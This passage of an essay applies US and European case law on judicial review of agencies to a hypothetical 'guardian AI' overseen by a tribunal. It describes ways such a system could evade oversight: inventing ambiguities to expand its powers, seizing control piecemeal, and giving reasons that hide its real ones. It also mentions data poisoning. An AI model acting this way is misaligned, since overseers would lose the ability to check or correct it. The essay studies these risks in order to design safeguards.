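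Someone who thinks judges should follow precedent regardless of the defendant might count this as a success. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, more cautiously conclude that AI should support human judges without trying to reproduce everything they do. Posner also argued in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

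Other scholars doubt that these systems interpret law reliably. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a panel discussion in which one speaker argued that language models do not respond as an ordinary reader would, because their design includes random and arbitrary choices. She also cited work by Google researchers on how someone could plant false information in training data for as little as $60, by buying expired web domains and uploading misleading content to them.

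Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that language models can reduce the role of judges' own choices by supplying objective evidence of what legal words mean. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the appeal of such apparently neutral analysis to legal formalists' hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of taking human subjectivity out of judging.

GPT-4o is an old model, and its results are weak evidence about a superintelligent system in either direction. Better engineering could presumably fix arbitrary design choices, but it is less clear that it could resolve the objection about objectivity. An interpreter of the mandate has to choose between the ordinary sense of the words, the purposes of the drafters and the practice of the states since they signed, and these can give different answers. A very capable system could apply any of these methods very well and still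 have no authority to choose one. The worry about planted information also remains, since anyone who wanted the guardian AI to have wider powers would have a reason to plant the reading that grants them.

### Nobody judges the limits of their own power

Lawyers have long held that no one may be a judge in their own cause. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that *Chevron* had left this principle with little meaning, because agencies could in effect judge the scope of their own powers. Roberts similarly wrote that statutory ambiguity about an agency's own power is "perhaps the occasion on which abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate".

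This rule applies however skilled the person is. A brilliant lawyer may not preside over her own lawsuit, even if she knows more law than the judge who does, because she stands to gain from a particular ruling. If she did rule unfairly in her own favour, her brilliance would make the unfairness harder to detect.

The drawback is that judges who read the mandate less well than the guardian AI will sometimes settle on a worse reading, which will then govern every later case. In the earlier example of a system that might be captured, the judge needed a likelihood ratio of about 110 to overrule it on a question about its own power, and her disagreement had a ratio of only 4. That disagreement alone would justify overruling the guardian AI only if wrongly approving its claim were at least 28 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. This is plausible for a claim to permanent control of every weather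 satellite, but much less so for a claim to inspect one laboratory.

A sceptic could reply that the tribunal also judges its own power, because each time it interprets the mandate, it decides how much the guardian AI may do without the judges' approval. Kagan made this complaint about her colleagues, accusing them of taking "exclusive power over every open issue" in regulatory law. Someone has to make the final decision, and whoever does will sometimes be deciding the limits of their own power.

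The final say on what the mandate means is safer with the tribunal because judges have less power to act on a wrong answer. They wait for someone to appeal, and they have no satellites or police. If Congress thinks courts have misread a statute, it can rewrite the statute, and countries could amend the mandate in the same way. Amending it could be slow, though, because the country that won the appeal might refuse to agree. If the guardian AI has the final say on its own powers, an amendment may not help, because the guardian AI would also decide what the amendment means.

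### What the doctrines did in practice

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) studied published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. The judges reviewed an agency's interpretation of a statute 1,558 times and upheld it in 71% of those instances. Agencies won 77.4% of the time under *Chevron*, 56.0% under *Skidmore* and 38.5% under de novo review.

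The *Chevron* figure is an average of two very different win rates. Judges settled 30% of the *Chevron* disputes at step one, and agencies won 39.0% of those. When judges found the statute ambiguous and went on to step two, agencies won 93.8%.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It counted a case as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's interpretation, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 57% of the cases and 64% of the 67 that judges decided by de novo review. For statutes that the judges found unambiguous, the paper reports an agency win rate of 19%, but 4 wins in 19 cases is 21%.

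| Period | How the judges decided | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2013 | All interpretations | 71% |
| 2003–2013 | *Chevron*, step one | 39.0% |
| 2003–2013 | *Chevron*, step two | 93.8% |
| 2003–2013 | *Skidmore* | 56.0% |
| 2003–2013 | De novo | 38.5% |
| 2024–2025 | All cases | 57% (52 of 91) |
| 2024–2025 | Earlier *Chevron* ruling still binding | 100% (5 of 5) |
| 2024–2025 | Statute unambiguous | 21% (4 of 19) |
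| 2024–2025 | De novo, Congress had left discretion to the agency | 89% (16 of 18) |
| 2024–2025 | De novo, all other cases | 55% (27 of 49) |

The result for delegated discretion looks much like that of *Chevron*'s second step. In both, the judge concludes that the choice belongs to the agency, and the agency then nearly always wins. Judges found delegated discretion in 18 of the 91 recent cases (about 20%), but reached step two in 70% of the older *Chevron* disputes.

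Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer who welcomes the end of *Chevron*, drew a different lesson in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). He thinks the lower win rate confirms that *Chevron* gave agencies an incentive to exceed the powers Congress had granted. He also denies that judges must find a statute ambiguous before they interpret it for themselves, since *Loper Bright* requires the best reading either way. He concedes that determined judges could find delegated discretion wherever they liked and bring something like *Chevron* back, but he believes that determining the limits of a delegation takes more legal work than *Chevron* required.

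The fall in the win rate is hard to interpret because the two studies cover different mixes of cases. Under de novo review, for example, agencies won 38.5% of the time in the older study and 64% in the newer one, or 55% without the delegation cases. That increase probably reflects a change in which cases get de novo review, rather than judges becoming friendlier to agencies after *Loper Bright*. In the older study, de novo review applied only to the minority of disputes that judges decided under neither *Chevron* nor *Skidmore*, whereas it is now the general rule.

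Ending deference also changes behaviour outside court. Agencies may write more cautious rules, which should survive challenge more often, while opponents may bring challenges they would once have thought hopeless. The agencies' win rate could then stay the same even if the doctrine had changed a great deal.

Comparisons within each study have a related weakness, because judges choose the category after seeing the case. A judge who thinks the agency is plainly wrong will tend to call the statute unambiguous, and one who thinks the agency acted sensibly may be more willing to find that Congress gave it discretion. The gap between 21% and 89% therefore partly reflects how judges sort cases. The smaller groups also contain fewer than 20 cases each, and none of these numbers measure how often the agencies were right.

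### An advocate who can always find a second reading

The step-two figure is still a warning for the tribunal's designers. Under a *Chevron* rule, the guardian AI would only have to convince the judges that the mandate was ambiguous. Human judges already differ widely on how often they find ambiguity. Gorsuch noted that some claim to find it almost everywhere, while others claim never to have seen it. Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies try to persuade courts that key terms are ambiguous or leave them discretion, because agencies win more often when courts agree. A superintelligent advocate could probably construct a plausible second reading of nearly any sentence.

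Skidmore respect is safer, but it depends partly on the quality of the decision-maker's argument. A judge who weighs that quality assumes that good arguments more often accompany correct readings. If the guardian AI can argue equally well for a wrong reading and a right one, the quality of its argument is not evidence for either reading, and the judge should give it no weight.

Consistency is easier to check, and American judges seem to value it. In the study by Barnett and Walker, agencies won 82.3% of the time when they defended a long-standing interpretation, 65.9% when the interpretation was new and 59.8% when it contradicted an earlier one. The tribunal could therefore require the guardian AI to publish its interpretation of the mandate's main terms before anyone has appealed. A later departure from that interpretation would count against the AI. It might foresee many of the disputes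 when it wrote its definitions, but it would also be held to them in cases where they were inconvenient.

### Applying the words to the facts

Many legal disputes are about whether agreed facts fit a legal term, and courts still defer to agencies on these questions after *Loper Bright*. The clearest recent example is *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, an asylum case. Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador in 2021 with his wife and child. He said a hit man who had shot two of his half-brothers was pursuing him, and the man's associates had repeatedly demanded money and once assaulted him. The immigration judge believed his account but decided that it did not amount to "persecution", which American asylum law requires.

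Federal appeal courts disagreed about how to review such a decision. Six considered the question afresh and five deferred to the immigration authorities, according to Valdez (2026) in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*. On 4 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices chose deference. A court may now reverse only if the evidence would compel any reasonable adjudicator to disagree with the authorities, as Dallas explains in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*.

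The justices relied on the immigration statute, in which Congress had made findings of fact conclusive in almost those words. They concluded that Congress wanted courts to give the same deference to the agency when it applies the legal term to the facts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* points out that the justices acknowledged the *Loper Bright* argument in a footnote but did not address it. Courts could still reach the opposite result under a statute with no such provision.

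The law professor Sarah Paoletti, in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted*, describes how the immigration authorities treat the same kind of question internally. Two months after the ruling, their appeal board overturned a decision that had protected a transgender woman from Jamaica, stating that it decides afresh whether the mistreatment she could expect would count as torture. The authorities thus look closely at this question when an immigration judge has protected someone, but ask the courts to defer to them on it when they have refused protection.

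In the spraying case, whether a failed monsoon is a "catastrophic risk" is likewise a question of both law and fact. If the judges ask only whether the guardian AI could reasonably call it one, they let the AI decide both what the phrase means and whether it applies. They can decide the meaning themselves by stating a general rule before they look at any forecast.

The rule the judges choose may even decide the case. If they hold that the states meant only dangers to humanity as a whole, the ban is invalid however reliable the forecast is, and the judges need no atmospheric science. If they hold that a regional famine counts when it would kill tens of millions, the ban's validity depends on the forecast, which they cannot check.

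### How the wording of the mandate brings deference back

A tribunal that interprets the mandate entirely for itself can still defer to the guardian AI, because the best reading may be that the states left the choice to it. If the states authorised it to take "appropriate measures" against "risks that it considers catastrophic", an honest judge would have to conclude that they gave it wide discretion. She could refuse a measure that had nothing to do with any risk and check that the guardian AI had considered the relevant facts. But the country could no longer win by showing that a failed monsoon is not a catastrophe.

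Drafters have good reasons to write this way. Kagan noted that Congress sometimes leaves a gap because neither side can assemble a majority or because nobody foresaw the question. States negotiating over a superintelligent system would have both problems. *Loper Bright* may also encourage such vagueness in the United States, since Congress could respond with more express delegations, an option mentioned in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024).

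More precise wording helps only to a limited extent, because the states would be replacing a vague word that judges could interpret with a number that only the guardian AI can estimate. If the mandate covers "events likely to kill more than ten million people", the judges can decide whether deaths from a later famine count, but everything else depends on a prediction. Courts defer heavily to agencies on predictions, as the Supreme Court insisted they should in *Seven County* (2025).

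Judges can more easily enforce limits that require no forecast. The states could list the activities that the guardian AI may restrict, such as work on engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, and the measures it may never take. A judge can check whether spraying particles is on the list. But the list will omit dangers nobody had thought of, and a body with a mandate to stop catastrophes would have to stand by until the states amended the list.

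When the wording remains unclear, judges could borrow a default rule from American law. The Supreme Court expects Congress to grant powers of great economic and political significance expressly rather than in vague terms. Under an older principle, courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. A tribunal could similarly hold that the guardian AI lacks any major power that the states did not clearly give it. The judges would only have to recognise that the text is unclear, not find the best reading. An advocate that could find a second reading of every sentence would gain nothing by it, because each new ambiguity would count against its own claim.

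The same rule could be disastrous if the judges applied it to everything. If the forecast was right and they lifted the spraying ban because the mandate was unclear, the harvest would fail while the states were still negotiating. The rule makes most sense for powers that the states could not easily take back. They can lift a ban on spraying next year if it proves a mistake, but they may not be able to recover the weather satellites.

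## Technical facts and predictions: how courts review expert agencies

If the judges decide that a regional famine can count as a catastrophic risk, they still have to address the country's second question, whether the spraying would make the monsoon fail. Ordinary courts face similar questions about medicines, reactors and fish stocks, and they rarely answer them from scratch. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In hard-look review, the stricter form of this test, they check that the agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that connect its evidence to its choice.

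In June 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test in two cases, ruling for the agency in one and against the agency in the other.

### Nuclear waste that never leaks

Before American regulators license a nuclear power plant, they must consider its effects on the environment, including those of its waste. To avoid arguing about waste again for every plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a table of standard figures for all of them. The Commission assumed that the most dangerous waste would release nothing in long-term storage once it was sealed in a deep bed of salt. No such storage site existed yet. The Commission admitted that water might enter and carry radioactive material to the surface, and it called the evidence for a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

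A federal appeals court struck the rule down because the Commission's doubts about storage could never affect the decision on any particular plant. In *Baltimore Gas*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed three points. The Commission had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants and was studying storage separately. The zero-release figure was a single line in a table that overstated other releases, for instance by assuming all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

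Taken alone, the last point makes *Baltimore Gas* sound like a harder case than it was. Nobody seriously disputed that the evidence favoured zero release. The parties disagreed about whether licensing boards should be free to weigh the remaining doubt, which the Commission had described at length. Its staff had estimated that a meteor large enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. Judges who relied on the case to accept the monsoon forecast would be deferring on much more than the Court did, because the country's scientists reject the forecast itself.

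### The airbags nobody discussed

The other case was about a car safety rule that the US government issued in 1977. It required manufacturers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically, so that people would be protected in a crash without having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of them, mostly of a type that people could detach and leave off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

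In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed on the main fault. If detachable belts would not work, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices would not consider them because a decision has to stand on the reasons the agency itself gave.

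Five of the nine justices also rejected NHTSA's reasoning on detachable automatic belts. The agency had cited "substantial uncertainty", but Justice Byron White wrote that it could not just recite those words without explaining the evidence it had. He added that NHTSA had apparently overlooked the effect of inertia. An automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until somebody detaches it, so the inertia that kept people from fastening ordinary belts would keep them using automatic ones. The other four justices thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

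The U.S. Supreme Court sent the matter back for NHTSA to reconsider, without ordering anyone to install airbags. According to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. White did not need engineering knowledge to see the point about inertia, and the justices did not need to know whether airbags were better than belts to see that the agency had never compared them.

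The two agencies differed mainly in what they wrote down. The Commission stated its doubts and explained why it set them aside, while NHTSA left out its best alternative. When humans write the explanation, an omission like this is a reasonable sign of a bad decision, because the officials may have been in a hurry or may have started from the answer they wanted.

### Should judges learn the science?

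Two American judges had already argued about how a court should handle science it does not understand. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the amount of lead in petrol. Scientists could not say exactly how much harm this lead did, because people also took in lead from other sources. The appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, upheld the rule by five votes to four. Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, wrote separately about how the court should review it.

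Bazelon thought it dangerous for judges without scientific training to examine technical evidence, because they would make mistakes without noticing. He wanted them to supervise the agency's procedure instead. They would make sure that the agency disclosed its data, let critics question it, and answered them in public, so that other scientists could find the errors judges would miss.

Leventhal agreed that judges should not settle technical questions themselves, but he thought they had to learn enough of the background to tell whether the agency was being reasonable. *Machine Rulemaking*, a Harvard Law Review note on agencies that use machine learning, traces to him the view that judges should look for substantive errors of judgment. He argued that Congress could safely give agencies such broad powers only because courts would check how they used them. He would have preferred no review to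 a pretence of review in which the court approved something the judges had not understood.

Bazelon's approach needs outsiders who can find the errors. Many independent toxicologists could argue about lead, but if the guardian AI published its whole atmospheric model, there might be no outsider who could follow it. Leventhal's approach needs a subject that judges can learn. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025) gives an example of one, a government model of the shrinking beluga whale population in Cook Inlet, Alaska, which a federal court reviewed. The statistics may have been complicated, but each variable stood for something people could describe, such as deaths from killer whales, and the court could discuss the assumptions without citing a formula. A machine-learning model may have no such variables. The judge might have to ask whether the engineers chose the right optimisation algorithm, and the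 engineers themselves could not tell her how the model's output relates to anything in the sea.

The monsoon forecast could resemble either of these. If the guardian AI's model uses sea temperatures and wind, a judge can at least ask why it assumes the sea will warm by a certain amount. If the model uses millions of unnamed quantities, background reading will not help her much.

In the same year as *Ethyl*, Bazelon applied his approach to the nuclear-waste table, sending the first version back because he found the Commission's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally have no authority to demand more procedure than the statutes do. The justices feared that agencies would otherwise hold something like a full trial over every rule to be safe. Judges could still ask whether the record supported a rule. Bazelon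 did so in 1982 and found a later version of the table arbitrary because of the same assumption, but the Supreme Court reversed him again in *Baltimore Gas*.

The limit in *Vermont Yankee* comes from American statutes, and the states that create a tribunal could avoid it. Their mandate could require the guardian AI to publish its data before it acts and to answer written questions from the affected country, or it could let the judges add procedures as they learn what they need. The extra paperwork would not burden the guardian AI, but delay could be harmful in an emergency.

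Procedure has become a heavy burden for human agencies, even without judges inventing new requirements. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes how changing one number in the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. It argues that courts have increasingly checked procedure instead of substance because the substance was too hard. It also recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, said during the deliberations in that case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

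### *Seven County* and its critics

*Loper Bright* ended deference on questions of law in June 2024, but it did not address whether judges owe deference to an agency's findings of fact (Miller 2026, *To Defer or Not to Defer*). In May 2025 the Supreme Court firmly endorsed deference in one large group of cases, those under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute behind the nuclear-waste case. The act requires a "detailed statement" of a project's environmental effects. Several counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The appeals court in Washington set aside the Board's approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none.

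Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" and not to "micromanage" choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He applied this deference to decisions about how much detail a report needs, which effects are significant and which alternatives are feasible. A court need not stop a project because of a defective report unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have decided differently with a fuller one.

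The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), objects to how the justices justified deference. They accepted that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law, which judges must now decide for themselves. A few sentences later, they treated the amount of detail in the report in this case as a matter of fact and agency discretion. Whether a question is labeled as one of law or as one of fact and discretion can now decide a case, and the comment complains that the justices gave lower courts no method for choosing between them.

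Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act because it distrusted agencies whose main business was development. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a response in the George Washington Law Review, argues that broad deference now protects agencies that see the environment as an obstacle to their work. He also expects these agencies to divide large projects into small ones so that no single piece looks significant enough to need an environmental report.

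A guardian AI could do both of these things. Because its mandate is to stop catastrophes, it might treat deaths from heat as outside its responsibility. It could also claim power in small steps. If it took control of weather satellites one at a time, with a good technical reason for each, judges who deferred on every order might never rule on whether it should control all of them.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, a commentary from Columbia Law School's climate law centre, reads the decision more narrowly. The justices called the question "not close", so the case did not test how far deference goes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result without relying on deference. They reasoned that the Board did not have to study the drilling because it could not lawfully refuse a railway over what the trains would carry. A tribunal would likewise not be relying on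 deference if it rejected the spraying ban solely on the meaning of "catastrophic risk".

### How EU courts review predictions

The EU's courts start with similar restraint. When an EU institution makes a complex technical assessment, the courts step in only if it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly went beyond its discretion. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Ministers from the member states had banned it because they feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people, although the EU's own scientific committee had reviewed evidence from Denmark and seen no immediate risk to public health.

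The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but need not wait until scientists have proved the danger. They may also reject their own experts' advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. That condition is hard for a group of ministers to meet, but a guardian AI would meet it every time it overruled a committee of human climate scientists.

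*Tetra Laval* (2005) went further. The European Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling machines. A lower court had annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice agreed. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters but held that judges must still examine:

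- whether the evidence is factually accurate, reliable and consistent;
- whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation;
- whether it can support the conclusions that the Commission drew from it.

Non-economists could see some of the faults. The Commission had relied partly on growing use of plastic bottles for milk, but only one of the three independent market reports it cited had figures on this, and that report forecast little growth.

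The Court of Justice also held that close review is especially necessary when a decision rests on a prediction, because the chains of cause and effect are hard to make out. In *Baltimore Gas*, prediction was instead a reason for judges to look less closely. Both courts had a good reason, since the agency is most likely to be wrong about predictions at the edge of science, and judges are least able to check them. In terms of the earlier calculations, the agency's higher error rate lowers the likelihood ratio judges need before they reverse, while their ignorance lowers the ratio they can supply. Whether judges should look harder at forecasts than at ordinary facts therefore depends on which ratio falls more.

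Judges are probably even less able to assess the monsoon forecast. But the *Tetra Laval* list can still help them, because it breaks the forecast into parts. They may be unable to tell whether the evidence supports the prediction that the monsoon will fail, but they could still check whether a rainfall record is accurate by asking the people who keep the rain gauges.

### How often agencies lose

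In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied how federal appeals courts reviewed decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. According to *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the courts upheld the agencies about 64% of the time, both when testing for arbitrariness and when reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute. Judges who knew less than the agencies therefore ruled against them in more than a third of cases.

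Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were also far more likely to find a conservative decision arbitrary than a liberal one, and the reverse was true of Republican appointees. The pattern was stronger when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein did not think politics dominated the votes, but they doubted hard-look review was a neutral safeguard and suggested that courts might have to soften it.

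Later scholars have questioned whether the official standard of review matters much. David Zaring (2010) found that courts often do not distinguish between the standards when they apply them. Richard Pierce reviewed such studies in 2011 and wrote that the different doctrines rarely, if ever, lead to different results. Other scholars disagree, and the wide gaps between standards in Barnett and Walker's study support them, at least for questions of law.

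Like the agencies' win rates on questions of law, these figures do not show how often the agencies were right, because challengers choose which decisions to contest. Research cited by Columbia Law School found that opponents took only about one in 450 decisions under the environmental statute to court between 2001 and 2013.

The political pattern in American judges' votes could recur on the tribunal along national lines. A judge's dislike of a policy is just as strong when the agency is right as when it is wrong, so votes that follow it don't help identify errors. The tribunal could easily have some judges from countries with deadly heat and others from countries that live on monsoon harvests. They would hear the same testimony about a forecast that none of them could check, so their sympathies could influence the decision more than in a case about seatbelts. Panels that mix the two groups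 should reduce the problem, given that the American judges' votes were most partisan when everyone on the panel came from the same side.

### When the agency relies on AI

American agencies already use AI, and legal scholars have started to ask how courts should review the results. *Machine Rulemaking* works through an invented case, similar to the monsoon ban, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that medicines with a certain combination of three features are extremely likely to cause serious harm in children. The FDA cannot explain the prediction and finds nothing in its past data to confirm it, but the model has done very well in tests. The agency therefore requires extra testing for every medicine with all three features.

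A court would probably uphold this rule. The FDA could not give reasons for the prediction itself, but it could offer what the note calls "second-order" evidence of how its engineers designed, trained and tested the model. Some scholars think this should be enough, since judges have never insisted on examining officials' thought processes either. Others think machine learning undermines the idea of accountable decisions. A third group expects agencies to pass the existing tests but still wants new rules.

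The note itself objects that a carefully built model can still produce absurd results. Amazon spent four years on a system to rank job applicants. It learned from the résumés of mostly male applicants and began to mark down any résumé with the word "women's". Engineers tried to correct it, but they could not guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon dropped the project.

The note also doubts that such a rule deserves the special deference of *Baltimore Gas*. Courts defer to the FDA because it knows about medicines, but a dispute over how engineers trained a model is about computer science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's question in *Baltimore Gas* was also hard, whereas an agency may use a complicated tool to answer an easy one. A guardian AI predicting a monsoon would qualify for deference on both grounds, since the question is hard and nobody knows more about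 it. If it used the same model to count the villages in a flood plain, judges would have no reason to defer, because a person could count them.

Another difficulty is that an AI's stated reasons for a decision may not be its real ones, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), by Arvind Salem, points out. American courts must set aside decisions that rest on factors Congress did not want the agency to consider, and an agency cannot tell which factors its AI used. Human officials also hide their reasons, and courts have dealt with this mainly by policing procedure. Salem thinks this works less well for AI. Officials swear an oath, laws protect them if they report wrongdoing, and freedom-of-information rules discourage misleading records. AI systems have no such safeguards to keep them honest, and agencies could choose not to use AI.

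Some scholars conclude that existing law is inadequate for reviewing AI decisions. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, calls the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act "ill-equipped" for AI. Courts normally test whether an administrative judge reasoned properly, and he argues that they cannot evaluate an AI adjudicator in the same way. He sets out to design a new standard for reviewing an AI's factual findings that would still fit within the Act. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, is more doubtful. He argues that neither legislation nor judicial review has the capacity or insight to control administrative algorithms, and he proposes an internal law for them. That could work in a ministry where some officials supervise others. But if the guardian AI wrote and applied its own internal law, the judges would again depend on it for everything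 they know.

Part of this criticism is about systems much simpler than a guardian AI. *Machine Rulemaking* imagines a model that handles disability claims and starts to delay everyone called Daniel, without recognizing that anything is wrong. A superintelligent system would understand why that was absurd, and it could write reasons that any judge would find clear. Salem's objection still applies, because those might not be its real reasons. Judges can still check an AI's decision for gaps in the reasoning and errors in the facts, as they do with human officials, so it goes too far to say that they cannot review it at all. But good reasons are weak evidence that a forecast is correct, just as good arguments are weak evidence that the AI has read its mandate correctly.

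Good reasons are stronger evidence that a policy is worthwhile when they come from a human agency than when they come from a guardian AI. In Stephenson's model of hard-look review, a thorough explanation takes so much work that an agency will produce one only if it thinks the policy is worth the effort. A guardian AI could produce one for any order with almost no effort.

Two proposals would shift courts' attention away from the reasons given for a decision. *Machine Rulemaking* suggests that agencies report every year on their models' errors and odd results, and that people be able to challenge the continued use of a model that has gone wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes "deference to audit", in which courts would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead check whether it had tested its AI against set standards. Agencies would also keep a file on each system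 and go through a new procedure whenever an update amounted to changing the rule. For a guardian AI, both proposals need people who can recognise its errors, and such people are hard to find when the subject is the monsoon.

### Five checks on the monsoon forecast

Courts use several checks when they review a technical decision, and some require far more expertise than others. The table starts with the least demanding.

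| Check | What the judge needs | Question about the monsoon forecast | Would a superintelligent author always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | A list of what the parties submitted | Did the guardian AI deal with the country's rainfall records? | Yes, for evidence it has seen |
| Contradiction with earlier decisions | An archive of past orders | Did it assume the same amount of cooling in an earlier case? | Yes, if it may explain the difference |
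| Unanswered objections | Enough background to recognise an evasion | Did it answer the country's climate scientists? | Yes |
| Untested alternatives | Common sense to list them, science to compare them | Did it consider spraying less, or in another season? | Yes, if discussing them is enough |
| The model itself | Expertise that no human has | Do the data and equations support the forecast? | No, if its predictions can turn out wrong |

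**Ignored evidence.** A clerk could do most of this check by going through the country's submissions and marking where the guardian AI responds to each. The guardian AI will have read and will mention all the evidence it has, so it can fail only over evidence it did not have, such as rainfall notebooks that a village school has kept for sixty years. The check is still worth keeping because it gives the country an occasion to bring the notebooks to court.

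**Contradiction with earlier decisions.** Suppose the guardian AI once allowed another country to spray, and assumed that the same quantity of particles would cool the ground half as much as it now assumes. A judge can see the discrepancy without knowing any physics. But *State Farm* lets an agency change its position if it explains why, and a superintelligent author can always find a difference between two regions to explain the change. The check becomes harder to pass if the tribunal holds the guardian AI to figures the AI published before the dispute began. Even then, the check won't catch a mistake that the AI makes every time.

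**Unanswered objections.** The country's scientists might object that the monsoon arrived as usual in the year after a large volcanic eruption. The guardian AI might reply that the eruption was too far north to matter. A judge with some background can tell that this reply addresses the objection, but not whether it is true. The guardian AI would have an equally good answer to every objection, including the correct ones.

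**Untested alternatives.** In *State Farm*, NHTSA lost because it had not discussed an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. Anyone can ask similar questions here, such as why the country may not spray half as much or stop two months before the rains. But the guardian AI would discuss every alternative people had thought of, and many more, and would reject them with estimates from the same model that the judges cannot check.

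A superintelligent author would thus pass the first four checks nearly every time, so judges would learn little from a pass, though they might learn a great deal from a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the guardian AI leaves a serious objection unanswered in one of every 1,000 wrong decisions and one of every 100,000 right ones. The likelihood ratio is 100. If the guardian AI is right 99% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, judges need a ratio of 99 to reverse, so an unanswered objection would barely justify reversal. But 999 of every 1,000 wrong decisions would leave no serious objection unanswered and would get past the judges.

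The guardian AI could fail a test of its model, because it does not control the weather. Judges who understand nothing about the atmosphere can compare a forecast with what happened. They could require the guardian AI to predict next month's rainfall at stations that the country runs, and count how often it is right. A poor result would be a good reason to doubt the ban, but a good result would be weaker evidence for it, because the test would cover only ordinary rain. The best evidence would come from a small trial with a forecast published in advance, but the ban forbids the spraying that such a trial would need.

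## Balancing rights against risks: the margin of appreciation

Even if the judges hold that a failed monsoon is a catastrophic risk and find no fault in the forecast, they still have to answer the country's third question, whether the risk justifies the ban.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has dealt with questions of this kind for decades. Anyone who believes that one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe has violated their rights can complain to it after trying the national courts. Several rights in the European Convention on Human Rights allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety or health. The judges leave each state some room, which they call the margin of appreciation, to decide what is necessary.

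### The schoolbook case

In 1971 English police seized hundreds of copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. English courts convicted its British publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws, and the authorities destroyed the books.

When Handyside complained to Strasbourg, lawyers disagreed about how closely the judges there should review the English courts' decisions. The British government wanted them to check only that the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the margin of appreciation. Some members of the commission that examined cases before the court did at that time wanted the judges to read the book and decide for themselves, which would have been close to de novo review. The European Court of Human Rights took a middle course in the *Handyside case* (1976). The judges would look at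 the whole case, including the book, and decide whether the reasons for the restriction were "relevant and sufficient", but they would not take the place of the English courts. They found no violation of free expression, by 13 votes to 1.

They left states a margin for two reasons. European countries had no common view of morals, and national authorities were in constant contact with their own societies, so they could usually judge better than an international court what morals required and whether a restriction was necessary. A restriction could be "necessary" without being indispensable, but it had to be more than useful or reasonable.

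Handyside pointed out that translations of the book circulated freely in most member states. The judges replied that each state could respond to conditions in its own territory.

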